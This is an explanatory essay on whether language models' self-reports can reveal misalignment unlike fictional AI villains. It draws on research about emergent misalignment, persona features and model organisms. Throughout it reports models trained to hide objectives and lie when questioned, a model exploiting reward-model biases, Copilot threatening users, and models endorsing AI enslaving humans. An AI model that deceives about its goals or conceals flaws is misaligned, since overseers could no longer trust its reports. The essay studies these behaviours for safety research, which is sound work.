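# Whether AI self-reports would miss misalignment that does not resemble fictional AI villains

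## What it means to ask a model whether it is misaligned

In research on language models, a self-report is a model's answer to a question about its own goals, values or behaviour, such as "I tend to recommend risky investments". Misalignment is a conflict between a model's tendencies or goals and what its developers and users intend. A tutoring model that praises wrong answers to keep students happy is misaligned, even if it is pleasant to use.

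A simple test for misalignment is to ask the model whether it is misaligned. The test works with some models that researchers trained to behave badly, which described themselves as harmful when asked. The dispute is over how the models arrive at that answer. Many stories about AI feature machines that turn on their makers, and a model trained on those stories may call itself evil because it has come to resemble one of the characters. If so, asking would identify models that resemble fictional villains but miss flaws too dull, subtle or strange for anyone to have written a story about.

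Developers have good reason to want the test to work, because the alternative is to observe a model's behavior, and nobody can observe enough of it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may give safe answers throughout a small trial and then reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests. According to the OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report similarly concluded that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict how models perform in the real world.

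Finding a flaw is even harder without knowing what it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted one hidden behaviour in each of 56 models and set an AI investigator to find it. With ordinary chat access and ten guesses at the end of each investigation, the investigator named the behaviour about 35% of the time. Asking the model directly takes almost no effort by comparison, and a true answer could cover situations that no tester had thought of. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Introspection Adapters* that auditing would be "far easier" if models could simply describe their behaviours, but add that current models' self-reports are often unreliable.

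### How a model comes to say "I"

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers build an AI assistant in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a neural network receives the opening of a document, such as a book, news article, piece of code or forum thread, and learns to predict what comes next. Predicting well requires a lot of information about the writer. For example, the network needs something like a model of Barack Obama to continue one of his speeches, and it needs to represent people's aims and tempers to continue their argument on a forum.

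A network at this stage does not speak as any particular character, so developers write a script with turns for a user and an "Assistant" and have the network fill in the Assistant's lines. One early recipe did this without further training, by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's question. Developers now add post-training to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and accurate and less harmful. When a chatbot says "I", the word refers to this Assistant. The network learned to write in the first person mostly from humans, and this still shows in some replies. When asked why humans crave sugar, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

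A model can produce a fluent account of itself that has never been checked against the network's actual workings. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) prompted Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan attribute the description to mimicry of human self-reports in the training text. They would call a self-report introspective only if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it.

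Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A company might use it to teach a general assistant about its products. The examples usually show a behaviour without describing it. A model might be fine-tuned on thousands of risky stock tips, with no sentence stating that it now gives risky tips. If the model later says that it does, the value of that answer depends on how the information reached it.

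A model's answer may draw on what it read about AI in training. Marks and colleagues mention the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as poor role models for a system that learns early in post-training that it is an AI. Training text also includes plenty of other material about AI, such as news reports and technical papers on how AI systems might deceive their makers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used a blocklist to find general discussion of AI and unfavourable mentions of intelligent non-human beings in a pretraining corpus, and it flagged 9.30% of the data. The blocklist probably also caught documents that mention AI only in passing, so the share that describes how AI systems behave must be smaller.

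They then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different mixtures and gave them scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option:

| Pretraining text | Misaligned option chosen |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| AI-related text filtered out | 31% |
| About 1% added documents on AIs behaving badly | 51% |
| About 1% added documents on AIs behaving well | 9% |

The bad examples made the model's answers worse than the ordinary model's on the first set of questions, but not on a second set, for which the team had written no matching documents. The good examples helped on both sets. These are multiple-choice answers from models without post-training, and they measure what a model predicts an AI assistant would do more than what the model itself would do with real power. Still, they are controlled evidence that descriptions of AI in the training text affect how a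 model plays the role of an AI.

### Dispositions, personas and planted flaws

A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way. Researchers establish it from the model's behaviour, never from what the model says about itself. If a model recommends high-risk investments in most of several hundred conversations about savings, it has a disposition to do so, even if it describes itself as cautious. Comparing a model's behaviour with its self-description is informative only if researchers measure the two separately.

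Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) measured models' behaviour and self-reports separately in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. To measure behaviour, they gave each model 320 provocative prompts, drew ten answers to each, had another model score the answers for harm, and kept the worst of the ten. To get self-reports, they asked the model whether it was aligned or misaligned, good or evil, honest or dishonest, and so on. The model had to pick a word, give a number or mark a point on a rating scale. In a less direct format, it answered an unrelated question in one of two languages, each of which stood for one of the traits.

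Their models had undergone emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples leads to broad bad behaviour. In the best-known example, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security hole and did not mention it. The model then gave misaligned replies to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, asserting for instance that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned replies to these questions. The broad misalignment did not appear when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, so Betley and colleagues suspected that the apparent intent behind the code matters more than the code itself.

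Discussing a model's intent involves the idea of a persona, a character with typical traits and ways of speaking that the model has learned from text and can play, such as a patient schoolteacher or a scheming ship's computer. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) ties the idea to what stays constant across everything one speaker writes. A person who is formal at work and casual with friends still has a single persona because their values do not change. Under what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, post-training selects and refines one such character as the Assistant. Researchers can push a model's output towards a character trait by using an internal direction that corresponds to it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that such directions exist within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, and remain largely effective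 after post-training, though the work covers only four traits.

This research often uses adapters and model organisms. An adapter, usually of a type called LoRA, is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. For example, an adapter trained on bad medical advice can make a sound assistant dangerous, and removing it restores the original model. A model organism, a term borrowed from biology, is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw so that they can test methods of finding it. One of the AuditBench models, for instance, has a planted habit of flattering its users.

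Sheshadri and colleagues made their model organisms by fitting adapters to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so to make the search realistic the team had to train a second adapter that taught them not to confess, and merge it with the first. Because the finished models were trained this way, we can learn little from their silence about whether a model that nobody had coached would know its own flaw.

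### Why a misaligned model might not say so

A misaligned model may say it is aligned because it is lying, because it does not know how it behaves, or because it knows but does not count that behavior as misalignment.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. Cooney and colleagues trained models that clearly do this. One of them, built on Alibaba's Qwen, acts on the belief that the user is a woman. When asked about this directly, it writes in its private reasoning that it knows the user is female and should deny it, then tells the user that it has no information about their gender. This meets the paper's definition of lying because the private reasoning shows that the model believed its answer was false.

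A model that doesn't know it is misaligned can give the same denial as one that is lying. It can have a habit without any information about that habit reaching the processing that answers questions about itself. Cooney and colleagues think one could probably train a model with misaligned goals that it would be unable to report even if it were honest. They also surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Some may have learned to say "no" as a reflex, much as one could train a model to call the sky green without it having any belief about the sky's color. A lie detector would not help with such a model because the model isn't lying.

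The remaining possibility is that a model describes its behaviour accurately but does not class it as misaligned. For example, a model that tells pensioners to put their savings into a single cryptocurrency might accurately report that advice when asked, yet deny being misaligned because it classes the advice as bold and useful. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), which found harmful models that call themselves aligned, raises a similar possibility, that harmful advice may seem normal to a malicious persona. Its models did underrate the harm in their most harmful answers, but they also overrated the harm in their harmless ones. Guessing towards the middle of the scale would produce the same pattern, and the paper advises caution.

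*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and then questioned them about hidden objectives. Asking about a hidden objective worked very well, but asking about harm worked less well. This may be because the models knew what they were doing but didn't consider it harmful, though other explanations would also fit. The practical way to tell whether a model is unaware of its behavior or disagrees that it counts as misaligned is to ask about its conduct as well as its character. If a model correctly predicts the advice it would give the pensioner and still calls itself aligned, it knew how it would behave.

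Self-reports might miss unfamiliar misalignment because the model does not know it has the trait, or because it does not label the trait as misalignment. Lying gives no reason to expect that asking would catch familiar misalignment but miss unfamiliar kinds, since a competent liar can hide a plan for world conquest as easily as a preference for bad investments. Lying matters here only when an experiment cannot distinguish it from an honest mistake.

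### Detection and identification

A model that correctly reports that something is wrong with it may still misdescribe the problem. Suppose a model's real flaw is that it gives unsafe financial advice, but when asked about itself it replies, "I am evil and want to rule the world." This counts as detection, because the model has correctly reported that something is wrong, but not as identification, which would require reporting what the problem is. A developer who believed the reply would look for attempts to gain power, might well find none, and could dismiss the report as a false alarm while the model went on recommending ruinous loans.

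Cooney and colleagues asked about twenty yes/no questions of a model organism built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose hidden objective was to exploit the biases of reward models, the automated graders that score a model's answers during training. It answered yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective. But it also falsely answered yes when asked whether it had a secret objective to take over the world, and falsely denied having been trained to exploit reward model biases. It came close to revealing its actual objective only once, when it answered that it would exploit a new bias if someone told it about one.

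Shenoy and colleagues describe an organism of this design that was also trained to conceal its objective, so the denials in this case could be lies, though lying would not explain the false confession to world conquest as easily. The ordinary Llama model, which had no planted flaw, also said yes when asked whether it had a hidden objective. The organism's "yes" was true, but a developer could not have used it to tell which of the two models had the problem.

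Even in easier conditions, questioning is better at detecting that a model has a hidden objective than at identifying what the objective is. In *Spilling the Beans*, the hidden objectives were written into the models' instructions, so the models did not have to work out anything about their own training. After the honesty training, questioning detected whether a model had a hidden objective almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98 (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, with a maximum of 1). But the share of the objective's details that the models revealed ranged from 28% to 100% across four tasks.

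The false alarm rate also varies widely between models. Cooney and colleagues asked unmodified models about four of the AuditBench flaws, such as inventing citations and self-promotion, which none of them had been trained to have. Llama 3.3 70B confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, and two Qwen models on 2.5% or less. A confession from a Llama model trained to have a flaw is therefore weak evidence until someone has asked the unmodified model the same question.

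## The argument from stereotype matching

When the unmodified Llama model confesses to a flaw that nobody gave it, the confession must come from something other than the flaw. It may come from stereotype matching, in which a model works out which familiar character it resembles and recites that character's traits. If models describe themselves this way, their self-reports have a predictable blind spot:

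1. A model infers what character it is playing from the way it has learned to behave.
2. When someone asks the model about itself, it answers as that character would.
3. The characters it can choose from come from human writing.
4. Therefore, a model whose misalignment resembles no written character will either fail to report it or report something else.

A purchasing assistant might learn to take bribes and sneer at the clients it cheats. Another might learn to favour suppliers whose names have an even number of letters, which also costs its clients money. The first can recognise itself in the many swindlers in human writing. Nobody has written about the second kind of buyer, and its closest match is an ordinary helpful assistant, so it sincerely but wrongly reports that it is helpful.

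### Support from the persona selection model

The best support for premises 1 and 2 is the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues use it to predict what a model will learn from a training example. They ask what sort of character would give the example's answer to its prompt, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

This accounts for some puzzling results. Training a model to use archaic names for birds also led it to state that the United States has 38 states. A person who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century, when the country had fewer states. The same explanation applies to insecure code. Slipping in a security hole unasked suggests malice, whereas writing one on request only shows that the programmer follows instructions. This would explain why the broad misalignment did not appear when the insecure code was explicitly requested.

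Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from inside the network. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in emergently misaligned versions of GPT-4o that they named the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the models behave worse, and suppressing it made them behave better. The same feature is active when the network processes quotations from morally questionable characters, so the fine-tuning seems to have drawn on characters already represented in the network.

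There is less evidence that models answer questions about themselves in character. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, a remark about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips" and planned to keep the goal hidden. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that Claude's training encouraged this goal. Because their opening words had already committed the model to having a secret goal, this is no evidence that Claude would volunteer one, but it does show a model using a well-known story to fill in a goal.

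A user's message can also give a model a villain to play. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* describes how, in February 2024, people told Microsoft's Copilot that its new name was SupremacyAGI and that the law required them to worship it. Copilot typically replied that it was their superior and master, and it threatened one user with torture and death. A message does not change a model's weights, so this villain came from the prompt. A developer who asks a leading question could get a similar confession from a model with no villainous disposition.

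### How weak evidence adds up

In a stricter version of the persona selection model, fine-tuning works roughly like Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. The network starts with many hypotheses about who is writing, and each training example gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it and less to the others. Marks and colleagues consider this version somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it can be used to calculate when training would favor the hypothesis that the model is playing a villain.

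Suppose that there are only two characters, a villain and a helpful assistant, and that the odds start at 1 to 49. Each independent example multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the behaviour is from the villain than from the assistant:

odds after n examples = (1/49) × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

A villain might be ten times as likely as a helpful assistant to tell a diabetic to stop taking insulin. If the odds of the villain start at 1 to 49, one such example raises them to 10 to 49 and a second raises them to 100 to 49, so two examples make the villain the better guess. A villain might be only 1.2 times as likely to overpraise a weak essay, in which case it takes 22 examples to make the villain the better guess, at odds of about 55 to 49. A villain is no more likely than a helpful assistant to favour suppliers with an even number of letters in their names,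 so the odds stay at 1 to 49 even after a million examples.

Fine-tuning sets often contain far more than 22 examples, and the insecure-code set had 6,000. A flaw can therefore be subtle, with each example only faintly villainous, and still lead a model to conclude that it is a villain. In this calculation, a model can still disclose a subtle flaw, but not a flaw with no resemblance to villainy.

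In real training, the examples in a fine-tuning set are rarely independent, because a thousand overpraised essays may all have the same innocent explanation, such as that the tutor praising them works with nervous beginners. If that explanation is available, the later essays add very little evidence.

More than two characters are also possible. In an illustration by Marks and colleagues, wrong answers to medical questions make it more likely that the Assistant is malicious, but also that it is being sarcastic. If a sarcastic character starts out three times as probable as a malicious one, and both are equally likely to give wrong answers, the sarcastic character stays three times as probable however many examples the model sees. A model that adopted the sarcastic character would report that it was joking, and a developer might accept this as harmless.

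A rare flaw can also be harder to disclose than a faint one. Suppose the villain is ten times as likely as the assistant to produce one of 100 training examples, and 95% as likely to produce each of the other 99, which are ordinary good work. The whole batch then multiplies the odds of the villain over the assistant by about 0.06 (10 × 0.95^99), making the villain much less probable than before even though the batch contains a serious offence.

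### Whether a model needs a ready-made character

So far the characters have been fixed options, but a good writer can invent new ones. Marks and colleagues describe simulating personas as a flexible ability that training can adapt to particular goals and beliefs. They also cite evidence that a network's internal direction for "evil" breaks down into smaller parts such as insults, psychological manipulation and conspiracy theories. A model might therefore build an unusual character out of ordinary parts. There may be no novel about a buyer who favours names with an even number of letters, but a capable model could easily write one. If the model can also recognise itself in a character it has invented, the argument's conclusion does not follow from its premises.

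One experiment shows that a model can take on an arbitrary trait from a description alone. Berglund and colleagues (2023), whose work Marks and colleagues discuss, fine-tuned a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but included no examples of German replies. When the researchers told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, with no stereotype of pangolins to draw on. The experiment did not test whether a model can describe its own behaviour, as a self-report requires.

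The persona selection model also weakens the argument it supports. If the Assistant's character explains everything a model does, misalignment should come from familiar traits, such as the ambition, megalomania, paranoia and resentment that Marks and colleagues list. Self-reports would then have little unfamiliar misalignment to miss. The blind spot matters in practice mainly if some of a model's behaviour comes from outside its persona, or if training can give the persona traits that no earlier character had.

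Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior comes from outside the characters it plays. They imagine a company that trains a model to keep users engaged. The training might produce a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character the current user finds most engaging, rather than giving one character that aim. The whole system would then pursue engagement although none of its characters wanted it, and each could sincerely deny having that goal.

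In a similar example they give, developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to lie, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 when asked such questions. That character would be telling the truth about itself, but a developer would form a false belief about the model.

The observations so far do not settle how complete the persona selection model is. Without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continues text much as a purely pretrained network would, with no sign of separate goals. But the Assistant's preferences also appear in text outside the Assistant's own turns. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message in which a coin flip decided between a probability exercise and a plan to poison a city's water. It wrote the result that led to the exercise 88% of the time and the other result 1% of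 the time. Across many variants of the test, its pretrained counterpart typically gave the two results about equal probability. Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes.

### The older argument about people

Psychologists had a similar dispute about human self-knowledge. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly have caused it, using theories they share with the people around them. Their explanations are right only when the true cause is a plausible one.

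In their best-known study, 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. Unlike the quality of the knit, a pair's place on the table is not a plausible reason for liking it.

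Nisbett and Wilson describe a study by Nisbett and Bellows that tested whether people identify the causes of their judgments correctly only when those causes are plausible. Women read a long file on a job applicant and then judged her intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility. The researchers varied five details, including her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women said how each detail had affected each judgment. For intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, their reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects. For the other three judgments, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11.

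Other participants never saw the file and estimated how details of this kind would affect their judgment. Their estimates correlated 0.98 with the true effects on the intelligence judgment and were as accurate as the readers' reports on the other three judgments. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a self-report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation.

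They compared this kind of self-explanation to deciding whether someone is a librarian by how well the person fits the stereotype. People who judge this way tend to ignore how few librarians there are. A model that made the same mistake would ignore its starting odds of 1 to 49 and call itself a villain because of a single overpraised essay.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate about their mental processes. They also accepted that people have private knowledge of their sensations, emotions and plans.

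### Replies from psychology

Smith and Miller (1978) objected that the claim was unfalsifiable as stated and lacked a definition of the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. When they reanalysed the job-applicant study, they found clear evidence that participants did have access to their own thinking. They recommended that researchers study under what conditions people have such access, instead of whether they have it.

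One condition is attention. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) argued that people can report what they were attending to if asked clearly and soon enough. In a card-sorting experiment it reviews, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon thought that the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's survey had questioned people in ways unlikely to produce valid reports. Kellogg's *When Can We Introspect Accurately About Mental Processes?* likewise separates automatic processes, which are unconscious, from those people deliberately attend to.

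This defence of human self-reports applies only weakly to a fine-tuned model. The examples that gave the model a habit are no longer in its context when someone asks about the habit, and training never required it to describe the habit. A model explaining its habit is probably more like a person explaining a reflex than a person describing a sum they have just done.

The best evidence that people do know how they decide comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed in nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for the homes. They then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute, and the researchers worked out the actual weights from their choices. The correlation between each participant's reported and actual weights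 averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. For homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 on average.

Morris and colleagues also ran the comparison with observers that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid the observers for accuracy. The observers still did worse than the participants, with average correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. This makes it hard to argue that the participants were only applying common theories or inferring their preferences from their own choices. The setting was favourable, though, because the researchers had told the participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose.

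People can also have access to their reasons and still invent some. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which participants choose the more attractive of two faces and then justify their choice. On some trials the experimenter secretly presents the face they rejected, and they explain why they preferred it.

The stocking study may not have tested introspection. According to *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), researchers have confused the process of deciding with its causes, and only the process is a proper target of introspection. Asking a model about misalignment differs from asking about either, since it concerns what the model tends to do. A shopper could know that she usually takes the last item on the table without knowing why.

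### What each explanation predicts

Stereotype matching is one of three competing explanations for what models say about themselves. The second is introspective access, in which the model's internal state causes the report, and the report contains information that an outside observer lacks. The third is that the model has learned a generic picture of AI assistants from text about them and repeats it regardless of its own behavior.

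A model with introspective access may still be unable to identify the problem. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested this with steering vectors, fixed directions that push a network's output towards a concept. They added a vector to a large Qwen model and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. At the most favourable points in the network, the model reported a thought in 54% of usable trials but named the right concept in at most 14%. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". It gave no false alarms in 30 trials without a vector.

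Some of the positive answers were probably not real detections, because the vectors also made the model more willing to agree to other strange suggestions. At one setting, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. But in the parts of the network that Lederman and Mahowald considered reliable, it reported injected thoughts more often than it agreed to any of the other suggestions. An injected concept is not a learned disposition, but a model could perhaps detect that it has an unusual disposition and still misidentify it.

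In the table, subtle misalignment means behaviour that a villain is only slightly more likely to show than other characters are, and novel misalignment means behaviour unlike that of any written character.

| Explanation | Villainous | Subtle | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype matching | Confesses, with a villain's typical traits | Confesses after enough examples, but may describe the villain instead of the flaw | Reports nothing, or the wrong flaw |
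| Introspective access | Confesses, with details that fit its behaviour | Confesses, with details that fit its behaviour | Reports at least that something is unusual |
| Generic picture of AI assistants | Gives the standard description | Gives the standard description | Gives the standard description |

A villainous model's confession could come from either stereotype matching or introspective access, so it can help distinguish them only if its details are specific enough to compare with the model's behaviour. Neither explanation easily accounts for models that do harm and still call themselves aligned. A better test is to train a model to have novel dispositions, such as randomly chosen preferences, and check whether it describes them accurately.

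Even then, a correct report could be an inference from evidence available to anyone, so Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers is useful here too. The observer can be a second model that reads the first one's training examples or its answers. If the second model describes the flaw just as accurately, the first model's report is not evidence of introspective access, though it could still alert a developer who had not known what to look for.

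## Models that behave badly and say so

Some misaligned models do report their own misalignment. Vaugrante and colleagues tracked these self-reports while making OpenAI's GPT-4.1 misaligned and then trying to repair it. They fine-tuned one copy of each of the model's three sizes (full, mini and nano) on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers, and another copy of each on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. They then tried to realign the copies with further training on the same trivia questions with right answers, or on coding tasks with secure solutions. None of the training examples included a request for a model to assess itself.

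At each stage, the team scored the models from 0 to 1, with 1 the most harmful. For harmful behaviour, they used the provocative prompts described earlier. For stated intentions, the models chose between a good and a bad option in imaginary situations, for example between avoiding harm and accepting it when it served their goals. For self-assessment, the team averaged the four formats described earlier. In the language format, for example, the rule was that harmless agents reply in French and harmful agents in German.

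These are the results averaged over the three sizes:

| Model | Harmful behaviour | Harmful intentions | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then realigned | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then realigned | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, harmful behaviour and self-assessment had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the models that behaved worse generally rated themselves as worse. But the mini model trained on insecure code behaved worse than the full one (0.56 against 0.41) and rated itself much less harmful (0.24 against 0.59). A developer relying on these self-reports would have wrongly worried more about the full model. In later work by Weckauff and colleagues, how well self-reports matched behaviour depended on the subject of the fine-tuning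 data.

### Self-reports after realignment

The self-reports were least reliable after the repair. Among the six realigned models, the rank correlation between behaviour and self-assessment, calculated from the published averages, is only about 0.4, which is very weak evidence of any relationship in so small a group. The trivia models show the problem best:

| Trivia model | Harmful behaviour, before and after realignment | Self-rated harmfulness, before and after |
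|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.64 → 0.00 |
| Mini | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.26 |
| Nano | 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.63 → 0.17 |

After realignment, the nano model kept about four fifths of the increase in harmful behaviour, but only about a fifth of the increase in self-rated harmfulness. A developer relying on self-reports to check the realignment would have thought it had removed most of the increase in harmful behaviour.

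Stereotype matching can explain this gap. Training on right answers may restore the helpful assistant's way of describing itself before it removes all the villain's habits. But some of the gap may come from how the team measured harmful behaviour. The team kept only the worst of ten answers, so a model that gives one vicious reply and nine decent ones gets a high score for harmful behaviour, even though it could fairly describe itself as mostly harmless.

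### Why the confessions fit both explanations

If fine-tuning turns the Assistant into a villain, the villain will give harmful answers and also call itself harmful, without needing to examine its own behaviour. Scores for both will rise together, and fall together when further training brings the helpful assistant back. Introspective access predicts the same pattern, because the internal state that produces the harmful answers would also cause the self-report. Vaugrante and colleagues measured only the models' outputs, and they accept that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without introspection.

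The trivia models may have called themselves harmful simply because they were trained to give wrong answers, and "harmful" is the wrong answer for a model that started out harmless. Realigning them on right answers would then reverse the confession too. This explanation is less plausible for the code models, which were not trained to answer questions wrongly but whose self-rated harmfulness still rose from 0.02 to 0.36.

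The details of a model's confession are better evidence than the fact that it confessed. When Vaugrante and colleagues asked models trained on wrong trivia answers what they would do if nobody controlled them, the answers included world domination, self-preservation and accumulating personal power. One model trained on insecure code said it would promote fascism, and another said it would steal the world's private data for profit. These are a villain's goals, and they have little to do with getting trivia wrong or writing insecure code. The answer closest to the training examples was "Spread misinformation", from a trivia model.

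But these answers are selected examples, and the questions invited dramatic replies by asking about total freedom. The team gave up on this format because many of the answers were ambiguous or random.

The self-ratings on other traits are mixed. The full code model rated itself 0.66 on the scale from good to evil but only 0.33 on the scale from honest to dishonest. Hiding security holes is dishonest, so a model with access to its own habits should have rated itself high on dishonesty. A model reciting a villain's traits might well rate itself high on evil. The full trivia model's ratings fit its training better, with 0.89 for unhelpful, 0.76 for dishonest and 0.56 for evil. These comparisons are weak evidence, because the ratings often differed across the four formats and the mini code model rated itself more dishonest than evil.

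### Where the villain comes from

Stereotype matching requires the model to have a representation of the villain before fine-tuning starts. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence of this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, where they report discovering a "toxic persona" feature. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into many simpler features, on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed pretraining text. They then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked out the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

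Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score carries much less information than a written example of bad advice, so they suggest that the training draws on something already in the network. In its private reasoning, one of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy" persona, and others referred to AntiGPT or DAN, characters from prompts that people use to get chatbots to break their rules.

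Subtle flaws in training data can also produce a villainous character. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on either obviously or subtly wrong advice, and the subtly wrong advice led to slightly more misalignment. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which many faintly villainous examples add up. Models trained on the obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers, which the researchers did not count as misaligned. Obviously wrong advice may therefore have been evidence for a joking character as well as a villainous one.

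In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the kind of text that such features come from. They found features that control misalignment in four open models and ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated them. Descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic or political opinion pieces ranked near the top. The models' real training data is not public, so the documents came from a similar collection of web pages. The ranking can't show that the top-ranked documents created the features.

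The features also produced several kinds of bad character. Depending on which of three features Vetter and colleagues strengthened in Google's Gemma 2, the same prompt led to a demand for worldwide worship, strict rules about how men and women should behave, or a call for mass mobilisation. Someone who expects a misaligned model to sound like HAL 9000 might not recognise the rules about men and women as misalignment.

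Fine-tuning on human-written documents about villains made models incoherent more often than misaligned. Vetter and colleagues then had another model write 1,000 questions and answers inspired by the same documents. Training on these made Gemma 3 give misaligned replies to 10.4% of the test questions, compared with 4.0% when the questions and answers were inspired by random documents. They suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character formed in pretraining to the assistant's role. The format of the examples and the style of machine-written text may also matter, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

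Tice and colleagues trained one model on ordinary text and another with added documents about badly behaved AIs. The second model chose more misaligned options than the first before post-training, but fewer after both had received identical post-training. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target.

### Whether fine-tuned models become a single villain

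If fine-tuning simply replaced the Assistant with an evil character, a fine-tuned model should behave like one that has been told to be evil. Li, Dai and colleagues compared the two in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They took 2,000 prompts from ordinary chatbot conversations and used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each was from the fine-tuning data. Another model then scored how evil the answers were.

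Fine-tuned models gave their worst answers to prompts that resembled the training data. Across four models trained on insecure code, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answer was averaged −0.75. When the researchers told the original models to be evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08, although these models gave more evil answers overall. In Olmo, however, the correlation was about −0.65 either way.

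Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona. It could still be a partial switch, with the model playing a villain in conversations that resemble its training and a helpful assistant elsewhere. That would make self-reports less reliable, because a question about the model's character may be very different from its training data. A model trained on insecure code could then play the villain when asked for a program but still answer questions about its values as the helpful assistant.

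Li and colleagues also changed the format of training examples while keeping their content, for instance by rewriting bad medical advice as code, and the resulting misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Under a simple version of stereotype matching, the same bad advice should lead the model to the same villain in either format.

Another way to look for a villain in a model is to compare its moral views with those of villains. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) gave models a questionnaire about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Three original models answered as eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard and a cult lieutenant, who scored low on care and fairness. Versions of the models trained on insecure code, answering as themselves, matched none of these characters. They still scored high on care and fairness, and their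 scores on loyalty, authority and purity rose.

However, all eight characters were human, so an AI villain might have matched better. A deceitful villain might also claim to care about people. The questionnaire is therefore stronger evidence against a switch to an openly cruel character than against a switch to a villain in general.

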